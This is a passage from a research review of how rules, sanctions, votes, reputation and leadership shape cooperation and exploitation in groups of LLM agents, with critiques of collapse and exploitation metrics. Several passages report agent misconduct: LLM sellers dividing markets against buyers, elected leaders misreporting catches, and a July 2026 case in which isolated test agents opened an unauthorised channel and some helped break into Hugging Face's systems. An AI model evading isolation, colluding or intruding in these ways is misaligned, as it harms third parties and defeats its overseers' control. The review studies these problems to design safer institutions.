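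With three rounds, hiding who would lose helped much less, and the poorest agent still dropped out in 65% of games. Chen attributes this partly to learning. After the first agent dropped out, agents inferred whom the rule targeted in 85 of 131 written explanations, and at least one agent did so in 43 of 44 games. But in most of the games where the poorest agent dropped out, it did so in the first round, before any agent had seen another drop out, so learning cannot explain those cases. More likely, agents with two rounds still to come saw less need to pay at once.

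Hiding who would lose also had a downside. In the three-round games where the richest agent loses, the share of agents lost rose by 29 percentage points when the prompt left out that rule. A rich agent can save itself by funding the target early, but only if the prompt warns it of the risk.

The stated goal also mattered. Replacing the instruction to become the richest with a cooperative goal lowered the share of games in which the group sacrificed its poorest agent from 87% to 68%. The competitive goal explains some of the sacrifices, but most still happened without it.

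### Labels, roles and wording

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a label alone can affect behaviour. The experiment put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into groups that had to agree on a leader or on members to remove. All agents shared one goal, and none gained by favouring its own family. When the prompt showed every agent's model family, agents were more likely to adopt the choices of those with the same label, and the groups' success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

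The researchers then shuffled the labels, so a copy of one model might carry another model's name. The groups split along the false labels, and also along arbitrary colours. Without labels, the divisions disappeared. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore recommend that agents see only the information they need for the task, while the program that manages them keeps a record of which model is which.

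Naming who is responsible for preventing a loss can also help a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked teams of one manager and eight programmers to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than that of software built by a single agent.

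Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety, and should fix problems in anyone's code, did not reliably close this gap. Having the manager appoint one programmer as safety lead worked better, though results varied across models. Combining the appointment with a written safety specification brought teams back to the single-agent range. These teams used newer models than Chen's game did, and their task was more realistic. The comparison between one responsible agent and eight suggests that a clause can fail because it makes too many agents responsible.

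Naming a victim can have the opposite effect when agents must approve the loss directly. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents voted on a law that would expel a group member. They approved it 8% of the time when a preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the expulsion was due later and the preview showed no victim.

A result from one wording of a sentence may not hold for another. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added single sentences to agents' profiles in a public goods game and tested 26 wordings of each. Every wording that told agents to maximise their money sharply reduced how often they contributed, by 79 percentage points on average. When the sentence described a dislike of ending up with less than others, half the wordings raised contributions and half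 lowered them. Chen tested two ways of naming the loser and found closely matching results, but compared them on only one model.

### Approving a rule before agents use it

Chen proposes that operators test a loss clause with their own agents before adopting it, and present the results as a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "safety case" to mean a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular context. The standard engineering definition, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, also requires a body of evidence to support the argument.

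The operator first measures the situation in which the agents will work: how unequal their resources are, how large the target is compared with the group's total, and whether any agent could reach it alone. In the example with 1, 5 and 6 units, the target is 83% of the total and no agent can reach it alone.

The operator then describes each candidate clause by three features: how much it concentrates the loss on one agent, whether it identifies that agent by a trait such as being the poorest, and whether the loss falls on those with more or fewer resources. "Poorest loses" and "richest loses" differ only in the last feature. These descriptions suggest what to look for but cannot replace a trial, because which of the two rules ranked higher depended on the model.

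The operator next runs trials with the model it intends to use. The operator sets limits in advance on how often the group may collapse and how often the group may sacrifice an agent it could have saved, and rejects any clause under which the group exceeds either limit. It approves a clause only for the model and situation tested. The operator must then watch whether losses keep falling on the same kind of agent, and repeat the trials after any change to the model, prompt, resources or rule. A clause that hides which agent will lose especially needs this monitoring, because agents can learn whom it targets.

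The procedure doesn't set the number of trials, although this determines how reliable an approval is. If an agent is never sacrificed in six games, the true rate of sacrifice could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take at least 59 games with no sacrifices. Chen's benchmark typically had four to six games for each combination of model, setting and rule, which is enough to find broad patterns across 228 settings but too few to approve a clause for one of them.

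Chen, the study's author, does not claim that the benchmark's numbers apply to real systems. The agents could not talk to one another, and the only loss they could suffer was dropping out. In real systems, a throttled assistant can recover and a budget cut can be partial, so agents may have less reason to fight over who bears the loss. Several of the seven models were small or older, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and newer models may respond differently.

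Trials with copies of one model would also miss problems that arise when users bring different models. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that safety tests should use representative mixtures of models in the setting where they will operate, because a model that is safe alone may become unsafe among others. In the pool game, a single Qwen agent was enough to make most groups of Gemini agents fail. An operator whose users can choose their own models would have to test a clause with many mixtures, and test it again as the mixture changes.

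## Do sanctions, votes and rules written by agents work?

The program in Chen's game carried out each loss clause, so the agents could not break it. But a ban on price-fixing or a limit on catches works only if agents comply or somebody makes them. A designer can impose and enforce such a rule, leave the agents to enforce it, or let them write it themselves.

### A stable outcome that the designer wants to remove

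In most of the games so far, the designer wanted to help agents reach an outcome they would all prefer. When sellers can collude, the designer instead wants to prevent the outcome they prefer, because it comes at buyers' expense.

In a market that Lin and colleagues used in 2024, two sellers offer the same two products and decide each round how much of each to sell. The price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity of that product on sale. Suppose one seller can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other seller's costs are the reverse. If each seller chooses the quantities that maximize its profit given the other's quantities, it sells 46.7 units of the product it makes for 40 and 26.7 units of the other. Both products then sell for 63.3, and each seller earns 1,444 a round.

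The sellers can earn more by dividing the market. If each sells 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Together they gain 711 a round, while buyers lose 889 of the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay.

A seller could raise its profit to 2,000 for one round by breaking this arrangement and adding 20 units of the other's product. But if the other seller then competes in every later round, the first earns 356 less in each of them than it would have by keeping to the arrangement. Dividing the market is therefore an equilibrium if each round has at least a 36% chance of being followed by another. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium, so the designer has to remove the market-dividing equilibrium and keep the competitive one. Real markets may have many more equilibria. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion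 from Strategy Graphs* (2026) counts 101 equilibria in a repeated game with only three possible prices, of which 28 are competitive, 48 partly collusive and 25 fully collusive.

### A written ban and enforced fines

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of preventing this kind of collusion. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against each other. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rule, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with enforced penalties.

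To apply the penalties, a program checked the public sales figures for signs of collusion, such as one seller dominating a product. An offending seller first got a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit and, as a last resort, a suspension. A seller that stopped dividing the market could earn credits that reduced its fines. Sellers saw their current status in the prompt every round.

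The researchers scored each market from 0 to 4 by how far it was more divided than in the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Markets with the highest score** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average score for pairs of Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. The penalties lowered the score for all six pairings.

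According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), sanctions are supposed to make collusion less profitable than compliance. In the example above, dividing the market gains a seller 356 a round. A ban without a penalty leaves that gain unchanged, while a 35% fine costs the seller 630 each time it is imposed. That fine therefore deters a seller that cares only about profit if it is imposed in at least 56% of rounds. A 100% fine would have to be imposed in only 20%.

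The threat alone did not keep most markets free of suspected collusion. The program issued at least a warning in 81 of the 90 markets and imposed 427 fines in all. The repeated notices may also have helped, but no group received notices without fines, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The score also covers only one form of collusion. If each seller offered 30 units of each product, the price would again be 70, and each seller would earn 1,500, more than by competing. The score would be 0, because neither seller specialises or dominates. The monitoring program might detect that the sellers' quantities stayed close together, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that agents could learn to stay within its fixed thresholds. The sellers' profits were 16% lower than with no rule, but this doesn't show how much buyers gained, since fines may account for part of the fall.

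A designer can also protect buyers by changing which side of the market posts prices. In the trading experiment described earlier, Chupilkin found that buyers received 84% of the gains when sellers posted fixed prices and 14% when buyers posted them. Both formats achieved only about two thirds of the possible gains, so the choice of format mainly affected how the gains were divided.

### Promises not to leave

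A bank run resembles a stag hunt. Depositors do well if everyone leaves their money in the bank, but each wants to withdraw if the others will. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested seven models in a bank run and two related games. In the bank run, 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw, and the bank had to sell assets at a discount once its cash ran out. In the debt game, eight lenders chose whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets would pay out later. In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers could each pledge one unit to a project that needed 14.

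The researchers compared a version without commitments with three kinds of voluntary promise, which the program then enforced:

- **Paid promises.** The bank, borrower or project founder offers agents money to commit their funds.
- **Unpaid agreements.** The same player asks for commitments without offering money, and agents can leave with a round's notice.
- **Coalitions.** The depositors, lenders or backers organise themselves, and members can see how much the others have committed.

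The table shows how often the bank survived, the borrower repaid everyone or the project launched. Each figure comes from 35 games.

| | No commitments | Paid promises | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bank run** | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| **Debt** | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |
| **Crowdfunding** | 77% | 97% | 86% | 86% |

Promising to pay depositors for staying can weaken a bank instead of protecting it. Suppose a bank owes depositors 100 and has assets that will be worth 110. If it promises them another 12 for staying, it owes more than it has, even if nobody withdraws. The simulation counts promised payments as debts, and banks used them sparingly. Depositors committed an average of 8.9 units under paid promises, 10.2 under unpaid agreements and 11.9 in coalitions.

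Money did persuade some agents. Claude Sonnet's backers never launched a project without payment, and launched all five with it. But even with all five launched, the total payoff was slightly lower than in the version without commitments, where no project launched and backers got their pledges back with interest.

Early promises seem to matter most. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of games succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some models may be more inclined both to commit early and to stay, so this doesn't prove that early promises caused the success. Agents that could make promises also had more information. Those that couldn't make promises had no way to communicate and saw only the overall financial position, one round late. Running the game with the added information but without binding promises would show how much the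 enforcement added.

Some models gained little from these measures. The two GPT models succeeded in only 10 of their 60 bank-run and debt games with commitments. DeepSeek's depositors avoided a bank failure in every game, even without commitments. Its lenders succeeded in four of the five debt games with a coalition but failed in all the others.

### Reputation, gossip and peer pressure

Agents can also enforce a rule by avoiding those who break it. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) put 20 GPT-4o mini agents, some prosocial and some self-interested, into three games: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and an investment game in which one agent could break a promise to share the proceeds. After each meeting, agents could write an assessment of their partner, score it from −1 to 1, pass on gossip, and keep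 or cut the link between them. The table shows cooperation over the last five rounds.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reputation and gossip** | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| **Reputation only** | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| **Gossip only** | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| **Neither** | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Reputation had a much larger effect than gossip. In the energy-saving scheme, about 90% of gossip was positive, so agents seldom used it to warn each other about free riders.

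These rates are much higher than those Tewolde and colleagues found with public records. One likely reason is that Tewolde and colleagues' agents could punish a defector only by defecting, whereas Ren and colleagues' agents could cut the link. Cooperators formed clusters and left defectors isolated. The groups without reputations also formed links, so being able to choose partners was not enough to produce the higher rates. The two studies also gave agents different goals, since Tewolde and colleagues told all of theirs to maximise their own points.

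In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested other forms of peer pressure in a fishery. The agents did not know the formula linking their effort to their catch. They could pay to punish one another, learn from the results of more successful peers, and propose a fishing norm in plain language and vote on it. Each run lasted 50 rounds unless the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved.

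The researchers then removed the learning, the voting or both, using DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Groups with voting alone lasted 27.1 rounds on average, groups with learning alone 17.6, and groups with neither 16.2. Learning from successful peers may have helped so little because the agent with the largest catch in a given month may be the one overfishing. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3.

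Punishment may have helped too, but the experiment doesn't show it. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in simulations with simple rule-based agents, whose cooperation then declined faster.

### Elected leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, tested leadership in GovSim's lake-fishing scenario over up to six rounds. Some groups had no leader, some had the same leader throughout, and in the rest, four candidates competed for the other agents' votes every round. Each round, the leader proposed a fishing policy and led the discussion, but agents still chose their own catches. The researchers gave leaders and candidates personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive.

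Across all the experiments, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more in total and survived 129% longer than groups with no leader. They also did better than groups with fixed leaders on average, but that average includes competitive leaders whose groups emptied the lake almost at once. The table shows the results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful. Equality is 1 when all agents catch the same amount.

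| | Total catch | Rounds survived | Groups surviving all six | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No leader** | 118 | 1.9 | 0% | 0.76 |
| **Elected leader** | 179 | 4.5 | 63% | 0.79 |
| **Fixed prosocial leader** | 221 | 5.8 | 90% | 0.97 |
| **Fixed altruistic leader** | 182 | 5.2 | 80% | 0.90 |
| **Fixed self-interested leader** | 165 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.76 |
| **Fixed competitive leader** | 101 | 1.1 | 0% | 0.78 |

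An operator who could choose a prosocial leader would have done better here without elections. Elections are more useful as a safeguard against a bad leader when nobody knows which agents are trustworthy. Voters mostly chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

However, candidates who lost an election could still fish. In groups with one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate took 11.5 units a round, when a sustainable share was about 6. The groups with a fixed leader had only one agent with an assigned personality, so they differed from the groups with elections in their members as well as in how they picked a leader. A fairer test would keep the same eight agents and change only how the leader is chosen.

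### Laws that agents write

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each agent could propose a binding law, written as a short computer program, after fishing and talking. A checker tested the law on a copy of the game and showed voters its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

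The five agents each needed 7 units a round, or 35 for the whole group, and an agent left the game for good if its catch and savings fell short. In the easiest version, the lake could supply 50 units a round. In the other two, its capacity shrank until it could supply 32.5 units or 28, which is enough for four agents but not five. Eight models played each version five times with the power to make laws and five times without it. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

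| Sustainable catch by the end | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| **50 units** | 52.5% | 75% |
| **32.5 units** | 5% | 5% |
| **28 units** | 0% | 2.5% |

Laws may have helped when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is weak. Successes rose from 21 to 30 out of 40 games, and the increase was not statistically significant after correction for the study's six comparisons. When fish were scarce, laws made almost no difference.

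The agents wrote 2,171 proposals and passed 531 of them. About two thirds of the laws they passed were catch limits, and more than a quarter were welfare measures. They often proposed expelling members, but when the preview named the victims, only 1.6% of those proposals passed. Many would also have expelled more agents than necessary. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 proposals that named victims would have removed at least two agents at once, although a full lake could feed four. Only one of the 91 passed, and it removed four agents, including its author, leaving a single survivor. That run is the only success in the bottom row of the table, and it counts as one because expelled agents don't count as starved.

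Three changes to the harshest version helped to identify the obstacle:

- **More reasoning** raised success from 2.5% to 27.5%. Agents proposed more expulsions and approved more of them, and all 11 successful groups had removed somebody.
- **A shared reserve** of 100 units had the same success rate, but 10 of its 11 successful groups kept all five agents.
- **A dictator**, who could pass laws without a vote, raised success to only 15%. Voting was therefore not the only obstacle.

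The reserve should have been enough for everyone. Five agents would be short by 7 units a round, or 84 over the game, if the lake was at its smallest but well managed. Each group only had to pass a law to share out the reserve and avoid overfishing, but 29 of the 40 failed.

### What a rule asks of agents

Enforcement seems to matter most when agents know what they are doing and profit from it. The sellers had a reason to ignore a ban that carried no penalty. Non-binding norms and policies still helped some fishing groups, perhaps because those agents lacked a plan more than the will to cooperate. Piatti and colleagues concluded the same about the original lake.

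Someone must also be able to see who broke the rule. The market's monitoring program had data on every seller's quantities. In Faulkner and colleagues' fishery, only the leader received the full record of catches, and the leader could misreport it. When the prompt permitted deception, the average total catch of GPT-4o groups with elected leaders fell from 179 to 168. The loss was modest, but agents in this game could soon notice for themselves that the lake was shrinking.

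Enforcement has to leave whoever provides it no worse off. An agent loses little by leaving a bad partner if others are available, but an agent that pays to punish a bad partner ends up worse off than one that lets others do the punishing. If a bank pays for loyalty, the bank bears the cost.

Rules also differ in how much skill they require. A seller facing a fine only has to notice that collusion is no longer profitable. Agents that govern themselves have to foresee a shortage, write a law that prevents it and persuade a majority to pass it in time. A weaker model may therefore do better under a simple rule imposed from outside than with the freedom to write its own.

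### Rules for agents that can be copied

Many of these rules come from human institutions, and some depend on facts about people that don't hold for AI agents. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that reputation and reciprocity rely on lasting identities, whereas an agent's operator can copy, replace or reconfigure it. In Ren and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, an agent earns 5 points for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation. Isolation deters an agent that can't shed its record, but an operator who could replace an isolated agent with a fresh copy without penalty could keep earning 5 points. None of the simulations above let a punished agent return under a new name.

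Törnberg proposes holding the person or organisation behind an agent accountable, and keeping records of what each agent did and which model it used. For example, in a journal he proposes for AI researchers, operators would earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others. The obligation to review would stay with the operator, however many agents it ran. Törnberg, who runs a journal of this kind, acknowledges that agents might write superficial reviews or collude to collect credits. Votes raise a related problem, since five copies of one model may share the same mistake, so their agreement adds little evidence.

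Agents may also develop rules that serve their own ends. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, warn that agents could get around the rules and penalties a platform imposes. Törnberg describes a case from July 2026, when about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and developed shared conventions and a division of labour. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn about the tests. Like the sellers who divided a market, these agents cooperated well in ways that harmed others.

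Törnberg therefore treats theories of human institutions as a starting point and proposes testing each rule on matched groups of agents. A useful test of the rules in this section would let operators replace penalized agents, and would compare fining an agent with fining its operator.

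## What do measures of collapse and exploitation count?

One of the fishing groups that wrote their own laws expelled four of its five members and still counted as a success, because the study treated only starvation as failure. Every measure of collapse or exploitation involves a choice about what to count, and two reasonable measures can rank the same groups in opposite orders.

### Measuring a shared resource

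For the lake in GovSim, Piatti and colleagues define survival time as the last month in which more than 5 tons of fish are available. The survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12 months. Neither measure counts how much the agents catch, so the researchers also report efficiency:

efficiency = total catch / (12 × 50 tons), up to a maximum of 100%.

In the earlier example, agents who each tried to catch 12 tons a month caught 160 tons before the lake was empty, so their survival time is 3 and their efficiency is 27%. If each catches only 5 tons a month, the lake survives the year and the group has a perfect survival rate, but it catches 300 tons, half of what it could have caught.

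Another GovSim measure, equality, is 100% when all agents catch the same amount. Groups of Llama-3-70B agents exhausted the resource in the first month of every run but still scored 91%, close to GPT-4o's 94%, because they had divided it almost equally.

The reserve gap that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use in the energy game combines the depth of a shortage with its duration. If *S*ₜ is the energy in the reserve at the end of round *t*, and *B*ₜ is the level at which the reserve regrows fastest, the gap over *T* rounds is

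(1/*T*) Σₜ max(0, *B*ₜ − *S*ₜ)/*B*ₜ.

Suppose *B* is 30 kWh and the reserve ends four rounds at 30, 15, 0 and 0 kWh. The gap is (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.625. A reserve that never ends a round below 30 kWh has a gap of zero, even if users switched off far more than necessary to keep it there.

Heavy use can also reduce the reserve's capacity, which lowers *B* and can make the gap look smaller. If capacity falls from 60 to 40 kWh, *B* falls from 30 to 20, and the gap for a reserve of 15 kWh falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report lost capacity alongside the gap, as well as the energy bought from the grid and a measure of how deeply users drained the reserve. They keep these figures separate because adding them up would require arbitrary weights.

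### When more cooperation is worse

In the pool game, the success rate is the share of groups that reach the target of 120 units. It ignores what the agents paid, so Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both scored 100% although Gemini kept four times as much. Huynh and colleagues therefore also report the share of the optimum lost:

1 − (units kept per player) / (units kept per player under the best policy for the group).

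At a risk of 10%, each Gemini agent kept 20 of a possible 36 units, a loss of 44%. At risks of 50% or more, Gemini lost nothing. Over all eleven risk levels, Gemini lost 21% and Grok lost 80%.

The 21% figure depends on which risks the researchers tested. Gemini's loss would be 38% if only the five risk levels below 50% were counted. The measure also values a gamble at its average payoff, so it counts caution as a loss even if the user would have wanted caution.

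Willis and colleagues use welfare efficiency, which is

(total payoff − lowest possible total) / (highest possible total − lowest possible total).

The table shows one round of their collective-risk game with four agents, at least two of whom must cooperate for everyone to get 2 points. Each defector also keeps 1 point.

| Number of cooperators | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total points** | 4 | 3 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
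| **Welfare efficiency** | 14% | 0% | 100% | 86% | 71% |

The cooperation rate is highest when all four players cooperate, although the last two each give up a point without helping anyone. Welfare efficiency accounts for this waste, but its percentages are hard to compare across games. If everyone defects, a group of four scores 14% in this game and a group of 64 scores 24%, while a group of any size scores 0% in the public goods game. In the shared-resource game, a group that holds back in all 20 rounds scores 95%, because the highest possible total requires everyone to hold back for 19 rounds and then take as much as possible in the last.

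Tewolde and colleagues count universal cooperation as 100%, but an individual model can score more than that. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, which can transfer points from other agents.

### Who bears the loss

In the loss-sharing game, Chen reports the share of agents eliminated, averaged over all games. This average is 17% if one of three agents is eliminated in half of the games and none in the rest, but also if all three are eliminated in one game out of six and none in the rest. We therefore can't use it to tell frequent small losses from rare total collapse.

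Chen also reports how often the group loses the agent that started with the least. This rate combines how often groups fail with whom the failure hits:

games that cost the poorest agent = games that cost any agent × share of those games that cost the poorest.

Suppose groups of one model lose an agent in 30% of games, and it is always the poorest. Groups of another model lose an agent in 90% of games, but it is the poorest in only a third of those games. Both models lose the poorest agent in 30% of games, although the second model's problem is that its groups usually fail. When the rule removes the poorest agent automatically, even the first pattern is weak evidence of intent, because the agents did not choose who was removed.

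When Chen deleted the words that named the loser, both how often games failed and which agent was lost seem to have changed. In the one-round version, the share of agents lost fell by 13 percentage points. If each failed game removed one agent in three, about 39 fewer games in every 100 failed. But the share of games that removed the agent that started poorest fell by 59 points, so the other 20 points or so must have come from failed games that removed a different agent. An agent that starts with more can become the poorest by paying more than the others, and the program then removes it.

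Chen's formal definition of exploitation adds the condition that the group loses an agent because of its rank, such as being the poorest, while the survivors still have enough to have met the target. If three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, losing the agent with 1 unit counts as exploitation as long as the other two still have their 11 units. Losing the agent with 6 units does not count, because the others have only 6 between them. This second outcome is worse, because the survivors can no longer reach the target and will drop out too. A change that turned exploitation into collapse would therefore lower the exploitation rate.

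The definition doesn't require intent either. The group would meet it even if the two richer agents were each waiting for the other to contribute. It would be better evidence of intent if agents could have reached the target at no risk to themselves and held back only when someone else would bear the loss.

### Comparing the worst and best equilibria

The price of anarchy and the price of stability measure how good a game's equilibria are. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines the price of anarchy as the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best possible outcome. The price of stability uses the best Nash equilibrium instead.

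In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, the only equilibrium has a total payoff of 2, and the best outcome has a total of 4. Both ratios are therefore 1/2. In the stag hunt, the hare equilibrium has a total of 4 and the stag equilibrium a total of 8, so the price of anarchy is 1/2 and the price of stability is 1. (When researchers measure costs instead of payoffs, both ratios are 1 or more, and higher is worse.)

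Adding a suitable contract to the prisoner's dilemma raises the price of stability from 1/2 to 1, because signing and cooperating becomes an equilibrium. The price of anarchy remains 1/2, because it is still an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect. Reporting only one of these numbers would make the contract look either perfect or useless.

The two ratios can differ greatly. In *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues describe users who choose between two connections and split the cost of each equally among those who use it. Suppose there are 100 users and the connections cost 1 and 100. If everyone uses the expensive connection, each pays 1, and a user who switched alone would also pay 1. Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and it costs 100 times as much as necessary. Everyone using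 the cheap connection is also an equilibrium. In any network where 100 users split costs this way, the best equilibrium costs at most 5.2 times the optimum.

Anshelevich and colleagues argue that the best equilibrium matters when a designer can propose a plan to everyone, since it is the best plan that nobody would want to leave. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati instead judge a designed rule by its price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. This test is safer when agents cannot communicate or may ignore a proposal.

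A worst case calculated over many possible games can greatly overstate the loss in one of them. According to *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026), equilibria in these auctions can lose up to 37% of the best possible value. But in one market of AI models, the typical equilibrium achieved 99.2% of that value, and one chosen to be as bad as possible achieved 98.8%.

Real agents can also do worse than the worst equilibrium. In the pool game, the price of anarchy at a risk of 90% is 0.2, but groups of Grok 4.20 agents kept only 0.13 of the optimum and groups of Qwen3-235B agents only 0.11.

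Other measures show how close agents are to an equilibrium. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) uses two of them. Regret is how much more a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its competitor set. NashConv adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, NashConv is 2 when both players cooperate and 0 when both defect, so a low value means nobody has much reason to change strategy, even if everyone is doing badly.

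Regret is also calculated as if the competitor would not have reacted to a different move. Two agents that cooperate for ten rounds because they fear retaliation each have a regret of 10 points, although the first defection might have lost them more points than it gained.

### A gap that depends on its reference

Chen's Institutional Alignment Gap is meant to measure whether agents reach a worse equilibrium than a rule makes available. It is the share of agents lost in groups of language models minus the share lost under a reference policy in the same settings.

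The reference policy is a program that plays for all three agents. It follows the equilibrium that saves the most agents and, if several save equally many, chooses one without exploitation if possible. At each decision, there is a 10% chance that an agent pays a random amount instead. A positive gap means the language models lost more agents than this program did.

The table compares "poorest loses" with "richest loses". The gaps are in percentage points.

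| | Agents lost, poorest loses | Agents lost, richest loses | Gap, poorest loses | Gap, richest loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference policy** | 4% | 26% | – | – |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 48% | 9% | +44 | −16 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 46% | 58% | +42 | +33 |

Chen reports that changing the rule moved Gemini 3 Pro's gap by 60 points. About 39 of those points come from Gemini's own losses and 22 from the reference program's. (The parts add up to 61 because of rounding.) More than a third of the published difference therefore comes from how the program's random errors affect its losses under the two rules.

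The same 22 points can reverse a comparison between rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano each lost fewer agents under "poorest loses" but had a larger gap. This will happen with any model that loses fewer agents under that rule, as long as the difference is less than 22 points. In these cases, an operator who chose the rule with the smaller gap would choose the one that eliminates more agents.

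The reference also determines whether a gap is positive or negative. All seven models had positive gaps under "poorest loses", where any loss above about 4% exceeded the reference. All seven had negative gaps when the rule removed an agent at random, because the reference lost 79% of its agents. GPT-5.1 had a gap of −38 points under the random rule even though it lost 40% of its agents, which is a large loss.

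### Do the signs survive without errors?

Chen states that every reported gap keeps its sign at error rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The claim about 0% conflicts with the definition of the reference.

Suppose that under the random rule, the agents plan to pay exactly the target between them in the first round. An agent that pays its share is safe, but if it holds back any of that share, the fund falls short and the agent has a one-in-three chance of dropping out. Chen's model assumes that agents care first about surviving, so none would deviate, and the plan is an equilibrium in which everyone survives. Such a plan exists in all 228 settings, because the group always has enough to reach the target.

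Without errors, the reference should therefore lose no agents under this rule, and no gap could be negative because no group can lose fewer than zero. A similar argument applies to the all-or-nothing rule, under which all seven models also had negative gaps. Five of them lost almost no agents, so without errors their gaps should be about zero.

The reference's loss of 79% is itself a problem, because errors at a 10% rate could not cause a loss that high on their own. Three agents make at most nine decisions in three rounds, so the chance of at least one error is at most 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. If the reference loses nobody in games without errors, its average loss cannot exceed 61%, even if every error eliminates the whole group.

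Errors alone also cannot easily explain why the reference lost so many more agents under the random rule than under "poorest loses". Under both rules, a group loses an agent whenever its first round falls short. Each game that fell short under "poorest loses" lost at least a third of its agents, so an average loss of 4% means that at most about 12% of games fell short in the first round. The same first-round play under the random rule would fall short equally often, and so would lose at most about 12% of agents, even if each of those games lost every agent.

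Perhaps the program loses agents under the random rule even when it makes no errors. To reach 79%, it would have to lose at least 46% of its agents in error-free games. No model lost more than 40% under that rule, so the gaps there could then stay negative at an error rate of zero. But in that case the program would not be following the cooperative policy in the definition. The reported rates or the claim about signs may instead contain a mistake. Chen says the code will be released, which should make it possible to check.

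Uncertainty about the reference makes the gaps less precise than they appear, but it does not affect the raw losses, which Chen treats as the main evidence. The 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro's gap under "poorest loses", 40.7 to 47.5 points, reflects variation among the settings but not uncertainty about the reference.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the reserve gap from the energy reserve's own regrowth. They separately calculate reference policies to find out whether users could have sustained the reserve. A different reference could change their conclusion about whether depletion was avoidable, but not the size of the gap.

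### Scores that depend on the other agents

A model's average score depends on which opponents it plays. Suppose an evaluator tests two models in the stag hunt, one that always hunts stag and one that always hunts hare. Each plays once against a copy of itself and once against the other. The stag hunter averages 2 points and the hare hunter 2.5. If the evaluator adds two more models that always hunt stag, the ranking reverses, and the stag hunters average 3 points and the hare hunter 2.75.

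Tewolde and colleagues note that in games like these, nobody can measure an agent's performance independently of a population. Their main average weights six entries equally, but two of these are Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, so Gemini counts twice. Scores can also change as more successful models spread. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-highest score to the second-lowest.

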